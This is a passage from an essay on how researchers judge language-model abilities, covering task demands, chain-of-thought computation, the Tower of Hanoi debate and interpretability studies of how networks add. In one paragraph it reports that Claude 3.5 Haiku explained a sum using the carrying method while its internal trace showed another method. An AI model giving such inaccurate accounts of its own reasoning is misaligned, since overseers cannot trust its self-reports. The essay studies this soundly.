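3. Predict where performance will recover and where it won't.
4. Check that the help doesn't itself solve the task.

Researchers can name factors in advance. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) work out where these models should succeed and fail from the fact that developers trained them to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model should be better at giving common answers than rare ones, as happened with 30 and 29.

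Removing an auxiliary demand is different from making the task itself easier. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give the example of an arithmetic test. Using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier, whereas replacing a word problem with a plain sum removes the need to read a story without changing the arithmetic.

Arithmetic with long numbers meets most of these conditions. Models often read digits in groups. Grouping them from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, so the groups in two numbers of different lengths don't line up. Voudouris and colleagues report that grouping digits from the right can greatly improve a model's sums. This change only lines up the columns, so the model must already have had much of the ability it needed.

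Some invented numbers show why the conditions matter. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a model has some ability. If it does, we expect it to recover with probability 0.8 once we remove the factor, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. When it fails to recover, the probability that it has the ability falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

If a second proposed factor fails in the same way, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 0.05. A defender can go on proposing factors, but each failure lowers the probability further. Now suppose the help is so generous that a model without the ability would also succeed with probability 0.8. A recovery would then leave the probability at 0.5, where it started.

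The vocal tract can't explain why the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky showed no syntax, because he was taught to sign rather than speak.

### Asking about grammar or measuring it

Millière and Rathkopf sort auxiliary factors into three kinds. The most familiar is the task demand, something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Levy studied an example from grammar. We can test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. We can also quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions, which even someone who speaks perfect English could fail to do.

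Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models. In one task, they measured whether a model gave a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied", and asked it which was the better English sentence. (Millière and Rathkopf attribute this prompt to Hu and Frank, but it comes from Hu and Levy.) Across all their tasks, measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best results, although a few models did relatively well with some of the questions.

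The difference matters because other researchers had drawn large conclusions from asking models directly. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models tended to say yes and couldn't distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave them. The models got all or nearly all of the pairs right, except for sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another. People judged those sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

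A second mismatch was that the people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact prompt that people had seen, two older versions of GPT-3.5 stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. So the demand did affect the older models, but their successors had overcome it by 2024. This comparison with people depends on how Dentella and colleagues marked the sentences, though. They marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted them.

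Comparing probabilities doesn't give the model the answer, but ranking two sentences is a different task from judging one. A model could consistently prefer the better of two sentences without drawing any line between good and bad English. The probabilities show that the models track the grammatical difference. Dentella and colleagues' result still holds as a finding about explicit judgements by older models.

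Hu and Frank also predicted where removing a demand would help most. Developmental psychologists have found that extra demands hide more of what younger children can do than of what older children can do, so Hu and Frank expected the same of smaller models compared with larger ones. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking with measuring, as before. For reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a list. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people want to say $3.

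The gap between the easier and harder kinds of test shrank as models grew. The effect was statistically significant for digit puzzles (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, just barely, grammar (*p* = 0.046). It wasn't significant for problems like the coat, where the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training and found that the easier tests revealed abilities earlier. If small models simply lacked these abilities, we would expect them to do equally badly on both kinds of test.

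Sometimes a model fails because it has misunderstood the task. In an n-back task, the subject sees one letter after another and says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as *n* rose to 2 and 3, and researchers suggested that it had a limited working memory like ours. Hu and Lewis argue in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that models do badly at least partly because they fail to understand the task or to stick to it. Inferring a memory limit from the failure was hasty, and it was also anthropomorphic because it attributed a human weakness to the model.

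### Nested clauses

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences of this type in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood close to its verb, as in "the man holds", but fell below chance when three extra words such as "near the cabinets" came between them. Humans also made more errors on these longer sentences, but they stayed above chance, according to the preprint, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021).

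A model that guessed would be right half the time. These models scored below chance, so something must have pulled them toward the wrong form of the verb. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier study of a different kind of network, offers an explanation. Its networks could track only one long-distance agreement at a time, while people could manage two but would presumably fail at three.

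Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had received instructions and substantial training with feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. Lampinen therefore added a short prompt with a few examples before each test. Large models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than had been tested on people.

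This kind of help needs checking because examples can teach. In the models' favour, the prompt contained much less than the human training did, and it worked whichever structures and words the examples used, so the models weren't just copying a pattern from them. The models may still have learned something general about nesting from the prompt, but people may have learned it from their training too. Lampinen reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have been above chance on the hard sentences at first. The comparison therefore no longer shows a human advantage, though we can't tell from it whether either group could handle these sentences before getting help.

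### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models could match or beat the average person at several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. If ABC becomes ABE, for example, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy and had perhaps relied on the familiar alphabet.

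Suppose the new alphabet begins R, F, T, B, Q, K, W, H. If RFT becomes RFQ, the last letter has moved forward two places, so BQK becomes BQH. The reasoning is the same as before, but the solver must also find letters in an unfamiliar list and count along it. Webb and colleagues replied that language models are bad at counting, and that counting is an auxiliary demand. Mitchell answered that counting can't be an auxiliary demand, since people solve these problems without it.

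Millière and Rathkopf side mostly with Webb. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. People may not number the letters, but they have to keep track of how many steps to take, which is easy when they can keep looking back at the list. This argument seems right, but it shows only that counting could explain the drop. Lewis and Mitchell's explanation also remains possible.

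The two explanations predict different results, so they can be tested. Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and reported that it solved the scrambled problems at roughly the human level. A program can look up that K is sixth and H is eighth, but the model still has to work out that the rule is "two places along". However, someone should read the code, because a program that tried out many possible rules would be doing the reasoning as well as the counting.

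Another test, which needs no code, uses problems in which the order of the alphabet doesn't matter. For example, if RFT becomes TFR, the rule is to reverse the string. Webb's explanation predicts that models will solve such problems equally well with a normal or a scrambled alphabet. If a model failed them only when the alphabet was scrambled, that would be evidence for Lewis and Mitchell's view.

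### Too little computation

The second kind of auxiliary factor, which Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck, limits how much computation the model can do on a task, rather than adding another task. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it gets one pass, and theorists have shown that many problems requiring a sequence of steps can't be solved in one pass. If it writes out a chain of thought first, it gets another pass for each token and can use what it has already written. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to doing a sum on paper instead of in your head.

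But a chain of thought adds content as well as computation, so an improvement could come from either. The workshop paper describes an experiment by Pfau and colleagues that separates the two. Models had to decide whether a set of numbers contains three that add up to zero. A set of twelve numbers contains 220 possible trios, which is a lot to check in one pass. The models had perfect accuracy when they could produce a row of dots before answering, and did no better than baseline when they had to answer immediately. The dots contain no information about the numbers, so they can't have supplied the answer. Pfau and colleagues had to train their models specially to use the dots, so we can't assume that an ordinary chatbot would benefit from them.

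In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a model that can do extra computation without writing anything. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, and the experimenter sets the number of repetitions. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions. Millière and Rathkopf tested it on a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks into jars to make lamps, then needs larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big, the jars or the glow sticks. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. With only two options, a single change from wrong to right could easily be luck, so the higher scores across whole tests are better evidence that more repetitions help.

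Later models have largely overcome this limit in everyday use because developers now train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The limit on a single pass remains, though, so a researcher who prevents a model from reasoning in writing before it answers should say that she is testing what it can do without written reasoning.

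### Interference from memorised answers

A model may also contain a working mechanism that another mechanism interferes with. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference, and their main example is a network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition. The network had to add two numbers below 113, starting again from 0 after 112, and it trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and did badly on the others. After about 1,400 rounds of training, a general method for adding began to form, but the network's answers to new pairs didn't improve much until about round 9,400. Over the next few thousand rounds, the memorised answers faded and the network became accurate on new pairs.

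Nanda and colleagues found that the network had begun to learn a general method during the roughly 8,000 rounds when its answers showed no sign of one. They worked out the method from the finished network, then filtered the earlier versions' outputs to keep only the parts that belonged to it. On new pairs, the errors in the filtered outputs began to fall long before the network's own answers improved.

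The filter keeps only patterns that depend on the sum of the two numbers, but this alone doesn't explain why it helped. The same filter didn't help during the early phase, when the network had only memorised, so it was revealing something that the network had acquired since then.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that this is too charitable, and that interference just shows that the competence is fragile. They reply that the competent circuit can be separated from the process that interferes with it. This is a good reply when researchers have isolated the circuit and shown that it gets the right answers by itself. They usually haven't done this for large language models, and until they do, blaming a failure on another circuit is no better supported than blaming it on noise in the room. Even if the competent circuit exists, it doesn't help people who have to use the network as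 it is.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent claim that a failure shows a missing ability comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose size could be gradually increased. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

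The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, they began to write less before answering, though they had room to write more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have basic limits in carrying out exact, step-by-step procedures.

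Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that listed the language model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later said that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but it makes three points that deserve an answer:

- The models had to write out every move, and long solutions don't fit within the output limit.
- Some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across.
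- When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one successfully.

The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. A perfect solver would also have scored zero on them, so those results provide no information about the models. But unsolvable puzzles don't explain all the failures, because models also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

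The output limit seems to explain only some of the failures. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. The models' reasoning also counted toward the limit, though it's hard to see how it could have used up the remaining 54,000 or so tokens.

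The program fails the fourth condition. For decades, textbooks have printed the few lines of code that solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could write them from memory. Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models the procedure and were testing whether the models could carry it out, which can't be tested if a computer does it for them.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper test. It used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four can take any number of pairs across by repeating a simple pattern. For the Tower of Hanoi, it asked models for a few moves at a time, so the output limit no longer mattered. The models still went wrong at around eight disks, which suggests that the limit was not the whole problem.

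So the excuse could be tested, and for the Tower of Hanoi it was at least partly refuted. It is less clear what the models lacked. Eight disks take 255 moves, and a solver who gets each move right 99% of the time will complete them all without a mistake in only about 8% of attempts. At 99.9% accuracy per move, that rises to 77%. A sudden collapse in the score can therefore come from a small, steady error rate rather than an inability to follow the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, and few people would write out 255 moves without a mistake either. To tell the two weaknesses apart, researchers would have to count errors move by move and check whether a model can continue correctly after someone fixes its mistake.

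## Mechanistic chauvinism: dismissing an ability because it works differently

People can also deny a network's ability because of how it gets its answers, even when it does well on a test. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist takes any substantial difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution isn't general, even if the model does as well as the average person or better.

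Addition is a good test case, since everyone agrees on the right answers and researchers have examined in detail how several networks add. Applied to addition, the chauvinist's argument is:

1. People add by lining up the digits in columns and carrying.
2. The network adds by another mechanism.
3. Being able to add requires the human mechanism.
4. So the network can't add.

### Does the ability require the human mechanism?

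The third premise is hard to believe as it stands. A shopkeeper can add by sliding beads on an abacus, a pocket calculator by working in binary, and a small child by counting on her fingers, though none of them uses columns of decimal digits.

Some abilities do require a particular mechanism because we name them after it. A bat that found its way by sight wouldn't be echolocating. The third premise is true of these abilities, but the conclusion is then modest. A network that can't carry digits, for example, may still be able to add.

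A critic could also define the ability so that it requires a human brain. Millière and Rathkopf object that a network running on silicon would then lack the ability by definition, so no experiment could be relevant. They recommend comparing people and models at the algorithmic level, which leaves out the hardware. This helps, but an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. Some people add columns of numbers from the right and others from the left, and a detailed enough description would assign different mechanisms even to these people.

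A more reasonable version of the third premise concerns evidence. If a child gets twenty varied sums right by carrying, we expect her to get most others right, because we know the method works for all of them. Twenty right answers from a network whose method is unknown give us less reason to expect this. A different mechanism is a good reason to test more widely before crediting the network with the ability. Under Millière and Rathkopf's description, even this caution seems to count as a bias, which is too strict if nobody has yet tested how far the network's method extends. But a critic who still cites the difference to deny the ability after the network has passed such tests is being chauvinistic.

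Mechanistic chauvinism is easy to confuse with anthropofabulation, which means exaggerating what people can do. Millière and Rathkopf separate them by saying that chauvinism concerns the process. Suppose a critic says that a network can't really add because it makes mistakes with twelve-digit numbers when it doesn't write out the steps. The critic overestimates how well people add in their heads, which is anthropofabulation. A mechanistic chauvinist may know exactly how well people add and find that the network does equally well, but still deny that it can add because it doesn't carry digits.

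### Adding by rotation

One can add without carrying by turning a dial. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3, which is the sum of 7 and 8 in clock arithmetic.

The small network that first memorised sums modulo 113 and then learned a general method uses a version of this, on a dial with 113 marks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the steps. The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their cosines and sines by a rule from school trigonometry:

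cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A similar rule gives the sine of the combined angle. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 37 = 113 is a whole number of turns.

One circle wouldn't be enough in practice. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by one scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the wrong answer win. The network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −2.

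Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly increased the network's loss, a measure of error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas.

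The network trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs but became nearly 100% accurate on the rest. A table of the training pairs would contain none of those answers, and one that also used the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* would cover only about 30% of them. So the network has a general method for this task, although hardly anyone would add that way on paper. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a "clever algorithm", which seems fair.

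### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else, and their methods are harder to work out. Researchers have proposed three accounts, which at first seem to conflict.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers to short problems such as 226 − 68. Each neuron responded to some pattern in the numbers. One, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm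 or a memorised table.

Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron, which favours answers from 155 to 165, narrows these to 158, the correct answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because neurons of other types still favoured the right answer.

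Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models add numbers in a way that resembles turning a dial. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. The position along the line gives the number's rough size, and the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

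Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by changing one number in a problem, then replacing the activation for the new number with a point calculated from the helix for the original number. They measured how strongly this pushed GPT-J towards the original answer. The helix scored 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activation. They also traced how GPT-J moves the two helices to the last position in the text, combines them into a helix for the sum and produces the answer from it. But they couldn't isolate how the model combines the helices, which is the crucial step, so the trigonometric rule that gives the account its name remains a hypothesis there. They also say that rotation may be one method among several, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix mattered less.

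Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described using the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the trace showed no sign of this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them without such guidance. The false explanation is a good reason not to trust the model's account of its own methods. But it isn't evidence that the model can't add, just as a split-brain patient's invented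 reason for getting up isn't evidence that he can't walk.

The trace has its own limits. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, then checked the results by intervening on the model itself. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In all three accounts, the model combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with exact information about its remainder, such as its last digit. The accounts may therefore describe the same parts in different words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the same sorts of properties seen in the Claude trace, including the last digit of the sum, and noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such neurons. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic when considered on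 its own, but it could equally be one of the neurons that produce the circle that repeats every 10. This reconciliation is still a guess, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding "remains open".

### Is "heuristics" a finding or a dismissal?

The word "heuristics" describes a finding about the neurons: each one responds to a limited pattern, no single neuron does the sum, and removing one type of neuron does limited damage. But Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the bag of heuristics with "a genuine algorithmic approach", and their example of a robust algorithm is the column addition that children learn. In that contrast, "heuristics" starts to become a judgment about the whole procedure, and that judgment needs other evidence.

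The school method of addition also contains memorised rules that each work in very few cases. A child adding in columns has to remember that 6 and 9 make 15, which doesn't help with 7 and 8. The method is general because of how it combines these rules. So finding limited rules in a network's neurons doesn't show whether the network combines them into something general.

Nikankin and colleagues' main evidence against a robust algorithm is that the model fails on some problems of a kind it usually gets right. They checked whether too few heuristics applied to the failed problems, and found that on average more applied to them than to the problems the model solved. The neurons promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. That could mean the model has a poor method, but we would also expect it from a good method with some noise.

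Giving the mechanism a more impressive name wouldn't make it more reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found their most detailed evidence of rotation in GPT-J, which got only 80.5% of the two-number sums right. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, though the evidence for rotation was weaker there.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their study. They defined the types of heuristic by patterns that people can recognise, so human bias may have affected the result. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas the school method requires separate digits. It is therefore hardly fair to criticise these models for not lining up the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions.

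A procedure can also look disordered because researchers are using the wrong tool. Earlier studies had suggested that small networks use a less interpretable method for modular multiplication than for addition, because the multiplication method seemed to involve every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that it looked this way only because it was analysed with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the method becomes clear.

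The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 9 by 27, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. The network adds the exponents by rotation. Nobody has shown that Llama's heuristics are equally tidy, but failing to find a single algorithm doesn't prove that there isn't one.

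### How people add

The chauvinist's first premise is also wrong, or at least too simple. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler watched young children solve sums and asked them how they did it. The same child would remember some answers, count up from the larger number for others, and sometimes break a problem into easier ones. Children tended to use a remembered answer if they were confident in it and count otherwise.

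Siegler reported in 1987 that averaging had hidden the variety of strategies children use to add. Their average solution times fitted the theory that children always count up from the larger number, but they did so on only a minority of the problems. A researcher who treated that strategy as "the human mechanism" would have set a standard that the children didn't meet on most problems.

Adults mix methods too. Many people would work out 36 + 59 in their heads as 36 + 60 − 1, starting with a rough sum and then correcting it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model, like many people, has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. The rest of its procedure differs from the standard methods, but people also use recall and shortcuts, so they can't object to a network merely for using them.

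People have a fallback when memory fails. A child who can't remember 8 + 7 can count, which works for any two numbers if she has the time. A model that must answer immediately can't do this, and that difference matters for how far its ability extends. But if we let the model write out its work, it can fall back on column addition, so we should compare it in that condition with people who have a pencil.

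### How general is general enough?

Millière and Rathkopf propose that competence should depend on how general and flexible a system's computations are, rather than on how closely they resemble human ones. This is a better standard than similarity to humans, but they don't say how much generality is enough. No person or machine can add numbers of unlimited length. A pocket calculator may stop at eight digits, and most people can manage only two or three in their heads.

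We have to choose a range of inputs before we judge what a network can do. Nanda and colleagues' network handles nearly every pair of numbers from 0 to 112, but it can't receive 113 as an input. It can do addition modulo 113, but it would be odd to say that it can add in general. The range should be one that typical people can handle under similar conditions if we want to compare a network with them, and it should cover the doses that doctors prescribe if we want to use the network in a hospital.

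Flexibility means using the same ability in different settings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in many texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected. A table of ordinary sums wouldn't help with journal volumes unless something connected the two.

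Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle rotate that circle by six places. The same 28 neurons did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes, for reasons that aren't clear, 114).

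In this case, the researchers' natural guess was based on small networks rather than people, and it was wrong. So we can also err by expecting a language model to work like another network.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons contributed in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from the lack of one.

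The overlap between formats is good evidence of flexibility, but the repairs don't show that the failed run could have calculated the answer itself. The copied activations came from a run on the same two numbers, in layers where a probe can already read off the answer, so the answer may have been copied with them. The repairs show only that the failed run could use the right result once it was supplied.

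### Lookup tables and Block's machine

Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a giant lookup table that gets sums right but isn't competent at addition, because it can't apply its stored answers to new cases. This is clearly true if the table only covers numbers up to 999 and someone asks for 1,000 + 1. But if the task is to add whole numbers from 0 to 999, a complete table of a million entries covers every case. It would even meet their own definition of competence, which is the capacity to meet the standard for a task under fair conditions.

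The philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table in 1981. He imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for a limited time, say an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line from it. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

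Nobody could build this machine. Even if a conversation could sensibly continue in only ten ways at each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block was making a point about what intelligence is, and for that purpose it is enough that we can describe the machine, though some philosophers think we can ignore the example because the machine is impossible.

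If Block is right, good behaviour over a fixed range, however wide, doesn't settle whether a system has an ability, because how it produces the behaviour matters too. This doesn't support the chauvinist's third premise. Block's machine lacks intelligence because nothing in it works anything out, and we can say so without mentioning how people think. The rotation network also differs from people, but it adds every pair of numbers by the same steps.

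This suggests adding to the standard of generality by also asking how many of the cases a system handles depend on the same parts. Deleting the entry for 36 + 59 from a table removes only that sum. Removing one of the five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' network makes its answers worse across the whole range. Switching off one type of heuristic in Llama has an intermediate effect, mostly damaging its answers to problems that fit the pattern. Reuse of this kind comes in degrees, so it won't sharply separate having a method from having stored answers. But it lets us say what a complete table lacks, without requiring the network to carry digits as people do.

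### When a different mechanism means different mistakes

A critic has good reason to object to a network's method if she can say which problems it will get wrong. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) mentions a small network, studied by Quirke and Barez, that could add five-digit numbers but failed on cases such as 77778 + 22222. The answer is 100000, and every column produces a carry that changes the next. Such sums are rare among random ones, so a network could fail nearly all of them and still score well on an ordinary test. A person who carries from right to left will find this sum tedious but not much harder than others.

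When asked which month comes a given number of months after another, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of questions correctly for offsets of a year or less. Most of its errors came when the answer went past the end of the year, as with two months after December. A model that rotated a circle of months would handle December like any other month, but one that adds first and converts the sum to a month afterwards can fail at the conversion. Feucht and colleagues could see this failure in the model's activations. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still calculated the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of their interventions, but it didn't reliably convert that sum to the right month (June).

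A difference in mechanism is good evidence that a network will fail in different ways from people if we understand the mechanism well enough to predict those failures. If we know only that the network works differently, we can't predict any particular failure. We can't even conclude that it will do worse, since people's methods also have weak points, such as forgetting to carry when adding.

### Tests that would decide

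To test whether a language model has a general method for addition, we need problems it is unlikely to have seen. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than the number of words in the training text of Llama 3.1 70B, so a random pair will almost certainly be new. Researchers should include sums with long chains of carries and put some of the problems into words or code. If a model is accurate on familiar sums of short numbers but almost always fails on unfamiliar ones of the same length, it is probably recalling stored answers. A gradual decline in accuracy as the numbers get longer fits a general method with a small chance of error at each step.

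Errors can help identify the method. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85. A model that estimates the size badly but gets the last digit right might also answer 85, so we couldn't identify its method from this mistake alone. But forgetting a carry always makes the answer too low, and it can't happen in a sum like 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. If the model sometimes answers 96 or 76 instead of 86, a forgotten carry isn't the cause, and a bad estimate is a better explanation.

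Interventions can test the method more directly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes an experiment on models that seem to have separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers change the activity of the units circuit so that the new last digit should come with a carry. An answer of 572 means that only the last digit has changed, while 582 means that a carry has reached the tens. This would tell us whether the model carries, which is a fair question about how it works. A more useful test of whether it can add is to change one intermediate value, predict the new answer for many different problems, and see how often the prediction is right, as Lindsey and colleagues did for one journal citation. This would help rule out a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each sum and therefore no intermediate value to change.

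All of these findings come from models answering in a single pass, and even the 2026 studies of language models used Llama 3 models from 2024. A newer model that writes a sum out in columns before answering may carry digits, at least in its written work. Researchers could test this by changing a carried digit there and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

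## Anthropomorphic projection: reading human mechanisms into a network's internals

Anthropomorphic projection is describing a network's internals as a human-style mechanism when the evidence does not single that mechanism out and the network may be doing something else. Mechanistic chauvinism is the opposite mistake, such as deciding that a network can't add because it doesn't carry digits.

### How a human mechanism gets into an interpretation

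Suppose a rail company uses a network to read passengers' emails and decide whether to offer a refund. The network offers refunds to 80% of angry passengers and 20% of calm ones, and a researcher wants to know why.

She starts from what a clerk would do. A clerk would notice that the passenger was angry and offer money to calm him down, so she hypothesises that the network recognises anger. She doesn't think of other things that angry emails have in common, such as exclamation marks or a demand for money. Any result that fits anger will then look like support for her hypothesis, even if it fits a demand for money just as well.

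Next, she writes 100 angry emails and 100 calm ones as labelled examples, records the network's activations on them and trains a probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe is right 95% of the time on new emails that she writes in the same way. But she imagines the angry passenger as someone who wants a refund, so nearly all her angry emails ask for one, and the probe may have learned to detect the request instead of the anger.

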